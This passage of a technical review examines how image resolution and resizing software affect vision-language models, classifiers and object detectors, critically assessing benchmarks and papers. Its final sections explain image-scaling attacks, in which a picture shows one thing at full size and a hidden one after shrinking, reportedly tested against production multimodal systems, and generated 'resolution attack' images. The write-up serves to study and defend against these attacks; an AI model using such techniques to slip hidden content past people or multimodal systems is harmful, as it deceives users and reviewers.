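More training data did not reliably help. SigLIP was trained on 10 billion image-text pairs and M2-Encoder on 6 billion, but both did worse than some models trained on far less. Models trained on DataComp-1B usually beat those trained on LAION-2B, which has at least 500 million more pairs. Pathak and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity, but they infer a dataset's quality from how well its models perform and don't measure it separately. The DataComp comparison supports their conclusion better than the SigLIP one, because SigLIP differs from the other models in more than its data.

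The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Versions of ALBEF and BLIP fine-tuned on captioned everyday photographs had lower WAR scores, mainly because of their results on EuroSAT and Aircraft. The metric may account for part of this, because if fine-tuning lowers full-resolution accuracy on aircraft towards chance, the correction lowers the robustness score too, whatever happens at 16 pixels. Among the detectors in *Robust Onion*, fine-tuning on COCO raised the relative robustness of one RegionCLIP model from 0.35 to 0.55 but barely changed FIBER-B's, from 0.62 to 0.63. Those tests used pixelated COCO images, so the detectors had been fine-tuned on the same kind of photograph.

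### Are models with larger inputs less robust?

Pathak and colleagues also found that models with larger inputs, such as 336 pixels, were generally less robust than their 224-pixel counterparts. They suggest the extra enlargement is the likely cause. A 16×16-pixel image must be enlarged 14-fold on each side to reach 224 pixels and 21-fold to reach 336. With 14-pixel patches, the 224-pixel input has 256 tokens, one for each original pixel, while the 336-pixel input has 576 tokens for the same 256 pixels.

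The comparison helps someone with 16-pixel pictures choose between two models. It is weak evidence that a larger input makes a model inherently fragile, because the 336-pixel model receives images further from the sharp ones it trained on. A fairer test would shrink the pictures by the same factor for both models, to 16 pixels for the 224-pixel model and 24 for the 336-pixel one. Relative robustness also divides by full-resolution accuracy, so if two models are equally accurate at 16 pixels, the one that is more accurate at full resolution gets the lower score.

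Nishikawa's experiment gives some evidence on whether enlargement itself does harm. It compared two ways of handling the same shrunken bird pictures. The first method enlarged them to 224 pixels for a network trained on sharp 224-pixel images. The second retrained the network at the small size and gave it the pictures at about that size. The table shows the second method's gain over the first, in percentage points, averaged over 30 training runs.

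| Network | 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +47.8 | +33.2 | +19.6 | +3.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | +37.2 | +27.1 | +15.2 | +1.4 |
| MobileNetV4 | +38.0 | +33.5 | +18.0 | +2.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | +25.4 | +3.3 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| DINOv2-L | +11.3 | −4.2 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| DINOv3-L | +7.0 | −10.7 | −5.8 | −0.9 |

The convolutional networks, in the first three rows, did much better without enlargement. ResNet-50's accuracy at 16 pixels rose from 23.9% to 71.7%, where guessing would be expected to give 17%, so the pictures still held enough information to tell most of the birds apart. The two large transformers did better with enlarged pictures at every tested size from 32 to 160 pixels.

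This counts against a simple rule that more enlargement makes models less robust, especially since most of the LR0.FM backbones are transformers. But Nishikawa warns that the two methods differ in several ways. A 32-pixel picture gives DINOv3-L four patches, compared with 196 after enlargement, and retraining on tiny pictures may have damaged what the network had already learned. Training networks on pictures that had been shrunk and enlarged again, as a third condition, would help separate these causes.

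A comparison of multimodal models in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) is consistent with the transformer results. As images got smaller, the performance of Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses a fixed input resolution, declined more gradually than that of Qwen2.5-VL, whose input size varies with the image. GPT-4.1's performance barely changed. The comparison covers few models, and they differ in many other ways, so the input method may not be the reason.

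### Adding low-resolution tokens

Pathak and colleagues also proposed a remedy called LR-TK0, which leaves the encoder's original weights unchanged. It adds a learned list of numbers, called a low-resolution token, to each patch's token before every transformer block. They placed tokens at every block because shrinking the image disturbed the early layers most.

The tokens were trained on pictures from an image generator, 30 for each of 7,000 captions. The original encoder processed each picture at full size, and a second encoder, with the tokens added, processed the same picture at full size and in smaller copies. Training adjusted the tokens to bring the second encoder's outputs close to the original's. It used no category labels and none of the 15 test datasets.

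| Average accuracy (%), before → after | 16 | 32 | 64 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 28.1 → 31.3 | 53.5 → 54.1 | 65.2 → 64.8 | 69.6 → 69.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 23.4 → 30.2 | 47.0 → 51.0 | 62.9 → 62.6 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 24.8 → 27.4 | 49.8 → 49.9 | 63.6 → 63.4 | 70.4 → 69.8 |

At 16 pixels, the tokens recovered between 6% and 15% of the accuracy lost relative to 224 pixels. At 64 pixels and above, they slightly harmed performance. WAR hides this harm at 64 pixels, where it rose for all three models even though average accuracy and plain average robustness fell. If the source resolution is known, software could avoid the harm by omitting the tokens for larger images, because the original weights are unchanged.

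The tokens are the same for every picture, so they can't restore the feathers or letters that shrinking removed from a particular one. They more likely help the encoder handle unfamiliar blur. Super-resolution methods, which try to fill in missing detail, lowered scores. In a separate comparison at 16 pixels, EVA-CLIP scored 25.0% on its own, 28.4% with the tokens and between 8.8% and 20.9% with five super-resolution methods.

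The exact design matters less at the smallest size. At 16 pixels, visual prompt tuning, an existing method that adds 50 learned tokens before the first block only, reached a WAR of 35.5, against 35.4 for LR-TK0. At 32 pixels, LR-TK0 reached 66.4, while prompt tuning reached 64.1, slightly below the unmodified model's 64.8.

*Robust Onion* extended the tokens to detectors by stretching one 32 by 32 grid of tokens to fit each layer. Training the tokens on driving photographs raised the detector GLIP-T's score from 31.4 to 45.1 on that dataset and lowered it from 46.6 to 43.2 on COCO. Retraining the whole detector raised the driving score to 66.4 but cut the COCO score to 3.0. The tokens thus preserved most of the detector's existing ability. However, the driving tests varied the weather and time of day, so the improvement is little evidence of how well the tokens work on small images.

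## Object detectors and the size of objects in pixels

*Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026) reports that reducing an object detector's input from 1,008 pixels to 644 lowered its score on the COCO dataset from 55.8 to 39.1 out of 100. The score for small objects fell from 40.3 to 12.4, while the score for large objects fell only from 70.7 to 65.4. Medium-sized objects also lost 15 points, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it attributes the loss almost entirely to small objects.

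An input size that suits the main subject is usually good enough for a classifier, but a detector has to find every car, cup and person in the picture. Singh and Davis report that the smallest tenth of COCO's objects are at 0.024 of the image's size and the largest tenth at 0.472, a difference of almost 20 times. In an image 640 pixels wide, those objects would be about 15 and 302 pixels across. Doubling the image's width makes the small object easier to detect, at 31 pixels, but it also enlarges the large one to 604, which may be bigger than the objects the detector was trained on.

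### How detectors are scored

A detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The scoring program compares them with boxes drawn by people, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box is correct if its label matches, its IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.5, and the program has not already matched a box with a higher confidence score to the same object.

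Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by adding boxes in order from most to least confident.

For example, a photograph might contain four cars, and a detector might return five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 100% up to a recall of 50%, then 75% up to a recall of 75%, and the detector never finds the last car. The result is

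AP = 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.69, or 69 out of 100.

COCO averages average precision (AP) over all object categories and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. AP50 uses only the 0.50 threshold. The stricter thresholds are harder to meet for small objects. A box that is two pixels too far to the left has an IoU of 0.96 if the object is 100 pixels wide, but only 0.67 if it is 10 pixels wide.

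COCO also reports AP by object size. Small objects have an area below 32 × 32 pixels, medium objects between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96, and large objects above 96 × 96. These areas are measured before any resizing. A car 90 pixels wide and 60 high in a frame 3840 pixels wide is therefore medium, even if resizing the frame to 640 pixels wide for the detector shrinks the car to 15 by 10.

*Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026), a study of detecting drones from the ground, counted the drones in each size class before and after resizing the images to 640 × 640 pixels. It split off an extra-small class for objects below 16 × 16 pixels. In one public dataset of 16,396 drones, resizing raised the extra-small share from 29% to 56% and reduced the number of medium drones from 4,493 to 1,651. A detector's score for "medium" objects can therefore describe quite different inputs, depending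 on whether the objects were counted before or after resizing.

### What recent tests of input size found

Some tests change the input size of an already trained detector, and others train a new detector for each size. Kim (2026) did both in *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection*, using RF-DETR-Large, a transformer-based detector trained on traffic images at 704 pixels.

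| AP | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 704 pixels, as trained | 32.7 | 5.2 | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| 1,120 pixels, same weights | 36.5 | 6.6 | 19.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,120 pixels, after fine-tuning | 34.7 | 6.8 | 18.3 | 48.1 |

Enlarging the image by a factor of 1.6 raised the score on large objects by 3.5 points without retraining, so these objects stayed within the detector's useful size range. The comparison that makes fine-tuning look harmful is unfair, because the fine-tuned run discarded boxes with a confidence below 5%, while the others kept everything above 1%. Discarding boxes can only lower the score, by removing correct detections from the end of the ranking. Kim also ran each configuration only once, on a competition server that has since closed.

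In another of Kim's runs, the setting "1280x736" was meant to produce a wide image, but the software read the height first and squeezed every street scene into a tall frame. The run scored 30.6, below the 704-pixel baseline. Its input also had fewer pixels than the 1,120-pixel square, so the shape may not explain the whole difference between those two runs.

In *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026) retrained 18 detectors at each of six image sizes, from 512 × 416 to 1600 × 1280 pixels. The source mammograms measured up to 3580 × 2812 pixels. From the smallest size to the largest, the median AP50 rose from 62.6 to 66.0 and the best from 67.0 to 70.9, though neither rose at every step. The gain was 7.4 points for the smallest third of masses, 0.7 for the middle third and 3.2 for the largest third.

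The smallest third of the masses each covered less than 0.28% of the image. An area of 0.28% is a square about 24 pixels wide at the lowest input size and 76 pixels wide at the highest, so these masses went from hard to see to reasonably clear.

The medians are less reliable than they look. Buyukdemirci and Saritas dropped every combination that scored below 60 on the test set, which removed 51 of the 108. The nine or ten detectors that remain at each size are not always the same ones, and the median at each size excludes any detector that failed badly there.

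In *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026), RF-DETR's AP rose from 37.9 with 1,120-pixel inputs to 40.5 at 1,344 pixels, then fell to 39.5 at 1,536. The 1,536-pixel model continued training from the 1,344-pixel one, so the extra training may explain its lower score. Sapkota and Karkee (2026), in *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation*, trained 15 YOLO detectors to find parts of young apples, each at 640 and 960 pixels. Larger networks did not reliably do better, and the best of the 30 results came from the second-smallest version of YOLO11, at 960 pixels.

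### Why large objects complicate training

In *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors*, Huang, Rathod and colleagues (2016) compared three detector designs on COCO and found that halving image width and height lowered accuracy by an average of 15.88% in relative terms, so a model scoring 35 would lose between five and six points. In many cases the higher resolution doubled average precision on small objects, and it helped somewhat on large ones too. They trained a separate version of each model for each image size, so the 15.88% doesn't include the effect of testing on a different size from the one used in training. A detector trained on full-size images would probably lose more if given half-size ones.

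Singh and Davis found that training on larger images hardly improved the detection of small objects, even though it gave those objects more pixels. They enlarged COCO's images, which are typically 480 × 640 pixels, and tested each detector at 1400 × 2000 pixels on small objects only.

| How the detector was trained | AP on small objects |
|---|---|
| 800 × 1400, all objects | 19.6 |
| 1400 × 2000, all objects | 19.9 |
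| 1400 × 2000, only objects under 80 source pixels | 16.4 |
| Several sizes, all objects | 19.5 |
| Several sizes, only objects in a suitable range (SNIP) | 21.4 |

Training at the test size gained only 0.3 points. Singh and Davis argue that enlarging the images makes big objects too large for the network to classify correctly, and that trying to learn from these objects harms the whole detector. At 1,400 pixels, the 302-pixel object from the example at the start of this section would be about 880 pixels wide, while the underlying network had learned from 224-pixel images.

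Leaving out the larger objects, however, made the detector worse. They were about 30% of the total, and without them it trained on fewer poses and appearances. SNIP (Scale Normalization for Image Pyramids) keeps all the objects but controls the size at which the detector learns from each one. It resizes every image to three sizes. At the largest, the detector learns only from objects up to 80 pixels in the original image; at the middle size, from those between 40 and 160; and at the smallest, from those above 120. The trained detector also runs at three sizes and discards boxes outside the right range for each.

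SNIP's score of 21.4 supports the explanation, since SNIP removes the oversized examples without losing variety. On all of COCO it scored 37.8, compared with 35.6 for ordinary training and testing at several sizes, and on large objects it scored 50.1, compared with 47.3. The 0.3-point difference in the table is too small to be strong evidence on its own.

Choosing one size for each image gives less control over the size of individual objects. *DyRA* (Seo, Yang and Kim, 2023) adds a small network that predicts a resizing factor between 0.4 and 2 for each image, which raised AP on COCO by 1.0 to 1.5 points across five detectors. The factor was below 0.5 for images with only huge objects and above 1.9 for images with tiny ones. For an image with both, it was near 1, a compromise that doesn't suit either size particularly well.

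### Aerial images and ground sampling distance

In aerial photographs, the physical size of an object usually says how many pixels it will cover. Ground sampling distance is the width of ground that one pixel represents:

object length in pixels = object length in metres / ground sampling distance.

A car 4.5 metres long is 15 pixels long at 30 centimetres per pixel, and slightly less than one pixel long at 4.8 metres per pixel. Resizing an image to half its width doubles the ground distance each pixel covers, for example from 30 centimetres to 60.

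*When Bigger is Worse* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Shermeyer and Van Etten in which mean AP fell from 53 to 11 between those two distances. Sharpening 30-centimetre images to 15 centimetres with software raised mean AP by 13% to 36%. Similar methods lowered the accuracy of image-text classifiers on 16-pixel pictures, as described above. A satellite image at 30 centimetres has much more detail to start with, and a detector may benefit from the larger objects even if the added detail is partly invented.

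Enlarging test images can raise or lower an aerial detector's accuracy, depending partly on the dataset. In *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs*, Varga, Koch and Zell (2022) trained detectors at image sizes from 256 to 1,024 pixels, then tested them at half, equal and double the training size. Halving the size lowered AP on all three datasets. Doubling it lowered AP on DOTA, a set of satellite images, but raised AP for most models on SeaDronesSee, a set of drone images of people in open water. Results on VisDrone, a set of urban drone photographs, were similar to those on SeaDronesSee, except for models trained at 1,024 pixels.

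Varga and colleagues conclude that the DOTA models are very sensitive to object size, but they don't establish why. Drones fly at different heights and point their cameras at different angles, so drone images may have prepared the detectors trained on them for a wider range of sizes, but nobody tested this. They attribute the VisDrone result at 1,024 pixels to the small number of high-resolution images in the test set, which means that doubling the resolution adds little detail.

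A detector can still benefit from enlarged images if it is trained on them. In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) trained YOLO detectors on VisDrone at 1,280 and 2,048 pixels, and AP was 3.8 to 5.3 points higher at the larger size. For the small YOLOv10s, AP rose from 33.7 at 1,280 pixels to 38.5 at 2,048 and 39.5 at 2,560. A typical VisDrone image is only about 1,360 pixels on its long side, so most of this gain came from enlarging the objects, with hardly any new detail.

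YOLOv10s at 2,048 pixels also beat the larger YOLOv10m at 1,280 pixels by 1.7 points, using about the same amount of computation. At least at these sizes, extra computation helped more when used for higher resolution than for a bigger network.

### Tiled detection and its errors

The usual software for tiled detection, SAHI (Slicing Aided Hyper Inference), runs the detector on overlapping tiles, converts the boxes to full-image coordinates and merges duplicates.

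Papers on tiling often report large gains, but Becker and colleagues point out that they usually compare tiling with whole images at low resolution. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of tiling from the effect of objects covering more pixels. On VisDrone, Becker's team compared tiling with whole images at a higher resolution.

| AP on VisDrone | Whole image, 1,280 | Whole image, 2,048 | Standard SAHI | Whole image at 1,280 plus tiles |
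|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10s | 33.7 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 35.0 |
| YOLOv12s | 32.6 | 37.9 | 31.0 | 34.9 |
| YOLO26m | 37.4 | 41.3 | 34.6 | 37.9 |

All seven detectors that could be trained at 2,048 pixels performed best on the whole image at that size. Standard SAHI did worse than even the smaller whole image. The tiles in the last column showed objects about twice as large as the 1,280-pixel training images did, which may explain some of the shortfall.

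Merging detections from different tiles can also cause errors. The common method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. If one tile contains 41% of a car and its neighbour contains all of it, the partial box and the full box have an IoU of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, both are kept, and the partial box counts as a false positive. Dividing the overlap by the area of the smaller box, as SAHI does by default, would remove the partial box, but it can also remove a correct box around a motorcycle in front of a bus.

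Becker and colleagues' alternative, SCAHI, combines the network's raw predictions before it decides on any boxes. It gives less weight to predictions near the edge of a tile, where the network may be seeing only part of an object. In an overlap of width D, a prediction at distance d from its tile's edge gets the weight

sin²(90° × d/D).

A tile's weight is 0 at its edge, 0.5 in the middle of the overlap and 1 at the far side. The neighbouring tile's weight at the same point is cos²(90° × d/D), so the two weights always add up to 1 and the overlap doesn't count twice.

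With identical tiles, SCAHI beat ordinary merging on VisDrone by 1.4 to 2.0 points. The first version's grid was so coarse that neighbouring objects could fall into one cell. When run on a single whole image, that version lowered recall by 20 to 25 points on objects that overlapped another of the same kind. A finer grid recovered most of the loss. With YOLOv10s, the improved version with tiles scored 1.2 points higher than detection on the whole image at 2,560 pixels, but used 2.8 times the computation.

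The case for tiling is much stronger on DOTA, where images are several thousand pixels wide and hold up to ten thousand objects. Becker and colleagues ran out of GPU memory when training on whole images at 3,072 pixels. Tiles merged with SCAHI beat the best whole-image result for every detector, by 4.3 to 5.6 points of AP50 at 2,048 pixels. The DOTA results are more relevant to ultra-high-resolution photographs, since few detectors can train on them whole.

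Lenhard and colleagues show that the improvement has a drawback. In a detector built to find drones, they cut images into 640 × 640 pixel tiles instead of resizing them to that size.

| Size of drone after resizing | AP50, resized → tiled | Drones missed (%), resized → tiled |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16 × 16 | 13.3 → 31.2 | 73.5 → 43.4 |
| 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | 69.0 → 70.8 | 22.7 → 17.2 |
| 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 | 75.5 → 74.7 | 13.8 → 9.8 |
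| Above 96 × 96 | 85.5 → 66.1 | 3.1 → 6.2 |
| All | 53.0 → 58.0 | 49.1 → 30.5 |

Tiling found many more of the tiniest drones, but it split large ones into pieces where tiles met. The share of detections that were false rose from 23.5% to 42.6%, and processing time rose from 12 milliseconds to more than 50. Someone guarding an airport might accept that many false alarms, but they would probably be too many for a system that acts automatically.

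### What a resolution curve should report

In the drone experiment, tiling raised AP50 by five points but lowered AP averaged over the stricter thresholds from 25.8 to 24.5. Plotting either overall average against input size would hide the fact that detection improved for tiny drones and worsened for large ones.

Overall AP can also stay flat while detection of small objects improves. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) found that raising the input from 640 to 960 pixels changed overall AP by −0.2 points, well within chance, but significantly improved AP on small objects, which the study had chosen in advance as its main measure.

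A resolution curve for a detector should therefore give precision and recall separately for each range of apparent object size. AP alone is not enough even within one size range, because it merges the two kinds of error. *CAppleNet* (2026) describes a detector for parts of apples whose AP50 slipped only from 92.1 to 90.7 when the input grew from 640 to 768 pixels. Overall precision rose from 85.4% to 92.4%, but recall for the stem cavity fell from 96.3% to 74.5%. (The paper also says that speed nearly halved, from 142.8 to 141.0 frames per second, so its numbers need some care.)

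The size ranges should use received pixels, since the network works with those. But enlarging an image moves objects from one range into the next, so a range's score can change because it contains different objects. Recording each object's source size as well solves this, because the source size identifies the same group of objects at every input size. The received size then shows how many pixels the detector needed to find them.

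Measuring precision by object size also requires deciding how to assign a size to false positives, because they have no real object to measure. Lenhard and colleagues left those entries blank. The size of the predicted box is a reasonable substitute, although a false positive that covers only part of a bus will then count as an error on a small object.

The test should also include images with nothing to find. Buyukdemirci and Saritas scored only the 219 mammograms that contained a mass and left out 3,781 that did not, so their curve can't show whether higher resolution produces more false alarms in healthy patients.

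Finally, each point on the curve needs several training runs. In the grape study, the gain on medium objects was 5.2 points, about four times the gain on small ones, but it varied so much between five runs that it could have been chance (p = 0.075). Most of the input-size comparisons above used only one run at each size.

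## When the resizing step changes the answer

Changing only the resizing software can lower a classifier's accuracy, even when the photographs, the input size and the named interpolation rule stay the same. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between training and deployment software, trained a ResNet-50 on images resized with the bilinear function in Pillow, a common Python library. The model's ImageNet accuracy was 76.6% when the test images were resized with the same function and 75.3% when they were resized with the bilinear function in OpenCV, another common library.

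The table gives accuracy in per cent for three versions of the network, each tested with six resizers.

| Resizer in training | Pillow bilinear | Pillow bicubic | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | OpenCV nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 72.1 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 75.2 |
| Random mixture | 76.2 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.8 |

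For the network in the first row, switching from bilinear to bicubic within Pillow barely changed the score, while switching libraries lowered it by more than a point. The likely reason is that Pillow smooths more for larger reductions by widening its filter, as described earlier, while OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic functions don't. The network trained on OpenCV's rougher images lost at most 1.4 points with any resizer, perhaps because its training images already contained some aliasing.

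Picking a resizer at random during training kept accuracy within a range of 0.7 points, but lowered it by about 0.4 points on images resized with Pillow's bilinear filter. This method works by training the network on many resizers, so it's not clear how well the network would perform with a new one.

### How much a different resizer costs

The main *SysNoise* benchmark tested each model with up to 11 resizers from the two libraries. ResNet-50 lost 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. Larger networks within a family usually lost less, and small networks built for phones lost more. MCUNet, which is small enough to run on a microcontroller, lost the most, with an average drop of 4.0 points and a maximum of 9.3.

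Changing the resizer lowered the average precision of a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on COCO from 37.4 by an average of 1.1 points, and by 3.2 at worst. The scores of models that label every pixel of a street scene hardly changed. These averages depend on which resizers the benchmark includes, and some of the 11 use nearest-neighbour interpolation, which a careful engineer would avoid for photographs.

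Resizing is one of several such mismatches. Decoding the JPEG files with different software lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about one point. Combining all the mismatches in the study, including lower numerical precision and a different rounding rule in a pooling layer, lowered it by 3.95 points, which made the network less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34.

Methods that make networks robust to other kinds of damage did not help with resizing. Training on heavily altered images or deliberately perturbed ones left the losses as large or larger. Letting the network adjust itself to incoming images raised ResNet-50's average loss from 0.75 to 4.67 points. *SysNoise* suggests that the resizing differences are so small that the adjustment does more harm than they do.

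*SysNoise* reports only average accuracy, so the number of photographs that switched between right and wrong is unknown.

Resizing can also distort the scores used to compare models. The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which runs real and generated images through a network and compares the statistics of the resulting features. Two identical sets of images score zero, and higher scores mean a bigger difference. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* took two copies of the same set of face photographs, reduced each from 1,024 to 299 pixels with a different resizing function, and measured the FID between them.

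Real face photographs resized with Pillow's bilinear function had an FID of 0.64 against the same photographs resized with Pillow's bicubic function. The FID was about 4.3 with the bilinear functions in TensorFlow and PyTorch, and 7.4 with nearest-neighbour resizing. Artificial faces from the generator StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against the real photographs when Pillow's bicubic function resized both. Switching to TensorFlow's or PyTorch's bilinear function therefore changed the score more than replacing every real face with an artificial one.

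Using the same resizer for both sets removes most of this error, but a poor resizer can still hide real differences. When both sets went through TensorFlow's or PyTorch's bilinear function, StyleGAN2's score improved from 2.98 to 2.75, although the generator was the same.

### Resampling damage in multimodal models

Multimodal models can lose much more than a point or two of accuracy on distorted images, though it's hard to say how much of the loss comes from resolution. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench mainly tests perception, and removing the images lowered accuracy by 47 points on average. MMMU-Pro contains harder problems from 30 academic subjects, and removing the images lowered accuracy by only 12 points.

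The benchmark has 49 distortions. It applies 42 of them at low, medium and high strength, and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, are either on or off. That makes 133 settings and 1,197 combinations of model and setting for each set of questions.

Accuracy rarely fell by more than 10 points. It did so in 58 of the 1,197 combinations on MMBench and in only nine on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues attribute 38 of the 58 losses on MMBench and all nine on MMMU-Pro to "spatial/resampling" distortions.

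Only three of the nine distortions in that category (enlarging, shrinking and pixelation) concern resolution. The others rotate, slant or warp the picture, or smear it outwards as if the camera had zoomed during the exposure. On MMMU-Pro, five of the nine large losses came from this zoom blur, two from warping and two from enlargement, both in Qwen3-VL-30B. The 100% figure is therefore very weak evidence about resolution.

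Enlargement was the most damaging distortion on MMBench. Enlarging pictures threefold lowered all nine models' scores by more than 10 points, and enlarging them sixfold lowered the scores by 26 to 34 points. This is strange because enlarging a picture removes no detail. Shrinking it to 15% of its width removes a great deal, yet the four model families lost only about 5 to 10 points.

The paper gives the enlargement's scale factor and mentions "interpolation", but doesn't specify the interpolation method or the final image size. If the code cropped the enlarged image back to its original dimensions, a sixfold enlargement would leave only a thirty-sixth of the scene, which could easily explain the 34-point loss. If it kept the whole image, the models' own software may have shrunk it again. These would be very different failures, so the loss shouldn't be taken as the effect of higher resolution.

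Saxena and colleagues also argue that how bad a distortion looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Weak "glass blur", which imitates frosted glass, lowered MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. The Spearman correlation between a distortion's strength and the loss in score was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. A stronger version of a distortion did less harm than a weaker one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro.

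This evidence is less clear than it looks, because the designers set the three strengths without asking viewers to rate the pictures. Glass blur usually scrambles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result. The benchmark's settings increase the smoothing, which may hide some of the scrambling. The "high" version could therefore be the milder one for a model.

Chance also affects the order of the losses. On MMMU-Pro, about 61% of the losses at the three strengths were one point or less, and when all three are that small, their order means little. Saxena and colleagues rule out sampling variance because the distortions are the same on every run, but a different set of questions could still change the order. The result for weak glass blur is more convincing because every model lost at least 5.6 points on MMBench.

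Unlike *SysNoise*, this benchmark also counts answers that changed. At high strength, the models' answers changed from right to wrong on 6.3% of MMBench questions, compared with their answers on the clean picture, and from wrong to right on 1.8%. Accuracy fell by about 4.6 points on average.

### Why a picture can change when it shrinks

The lack of smoothing that causes accidental errors also lets someone make an image that shows one thing at full size and another when software shrinks it. Xiao and colleagues described this technique, called an image-scaling attack, in 2019. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced it to the way many resizers ignore most of the source image.

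To compute each new pixel, a resizer reads a small window of old ones. Let k be the width of that window in source pixels and b the factor by which the image's width and height shrink. Then

share of source pixels read ≤ (k/b)², up to a maximum of 1.

Nearest-neighbour interpolation uses one source pixel for each output pixel, so k = 1. When it reduces width and height twentyfold, it uses at most (1/20)² of the source pixels, or one in 400. For example, a square photograph 4,480 pixels wide has about 20 million pixels, but its 224-pixel copy depends on only 50,176 of them. The other 399 in every 400 make up nearly all of what a person sees in the original and have no effect on the copy.

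The table gives the largest possible share for four methods.

| Method | Width of window | Halved | Reduced fivefold | Reduced twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 25% | 4% | 0.25% |
| Bilinear without smoothing | 2 | 100% | 16% | 1% |
| Bicubic without smoothing | 4 | 100% | 64% | 4% |
| Area averaging | b | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used the fixed windows in the second and third rows. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic windows grew in proportion to the reduction, so they covered the whole image. All three libraries also offered area averaging, which takes the plain average of every pixel in the window. (These were versions from around 2019, and later ones may behave differently.)

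The exposure grows with source resolution because b does. Shrinking an 8K photograph to 224 by 224 pixels with nearest-neighbour interpolation uses only one source pixel in about 660. If the resolution the model receives is fixed, someone can therefore increase the share of ignored pixels by uploading an image with more pixels.

Quiring and colleagues altered 600 ImageNet photographs so that a different picture would appear when each was shrunk. VGG19, an older classifier, nearly always gave the shrunken image the hidden picture's label. The attack's lowest success rate was 87%, with Pillow's bilinear function.

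When 36 people looked at the large images, they missed most of the alterations for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the reduction was more than fivefold. For Pillow's bilinear and bicubic functions, they always saw the hidden picture. Pillow's smoothing did little to stop the shrunken picture from changing, but it required so many alterations that they became visible. This helps only if somebody looks at the full-size image.

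In August 2020, the team's university quoted one of the researchers, Konrad Rieck, as saying that nobody had yet reported a real attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020). Five years later, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, the security company Trail of Bits described its successful tests against several production multimodal systems.

### Images generated to have two meanings

Better smoothing does not prevent every change of meaning, because some pictures look like something else when they are small. In *Resolution Attack*, Yu and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures whose fine detail shows one subject and whose coarse shapes show another, such as a guitar that looks like a dog from far away. These images don't depend on aliasing, because a good resizer correctly removes the fine detail and keeps the coarse shapes that look like a dog.

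The main experiment used 1,000 images of 512 by 512 pixels, made from ten descriptions of the large subject. The small subject was always a dog. Yu and colleagues shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and gave both versions to five ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers' usual preprocessing resized both versions to between 224 and 384 pixels, which left the small one enlarged and blurred.

One proposed measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the proportion of cases in which the classifier gives each version of an image its intended label, for example "guitar" for the large version and "dog" for the small one.

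| Classifier | Large image labelled as intended (%) | Small image labelled as intended (%) | Reported success rate (%) | Share of all images, if the rate is conditional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 49 |
| VGG19 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 61.6 | 40 |
| InceptionV3 | 76.7 | 43.3 | 43.6 | 33 |
| EfficientNet | 89.6 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 61 |
| DenseNet | 69.8 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 42 |

The reported rates probably cover only the images whose large version the classifier labelled as intended. They can't be shares of all the images, because ResNet-50 labelled only 68.5% of the large images as intended, so it can't have labelled both versions as intended in 71.4% of cases. The figures for InceptionV3 and EfficientNet are inconsistent in the same way. Assuming this reading is right, the last column multiplies each reported rate by the share of large images labelled as intended, which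 lowers the success rates to between 33% and 61%.

In additional tests, success rates were 33.3% for CLIP, 41.3% and 44.1% for two vision transformers, and 63.6% for LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model that answered a question about the subject of each picture. Yu and colleagues also report that 768-pixel images worked better than 512-pixel ones, by 6.1 to 25.3 points across the five classifiers.

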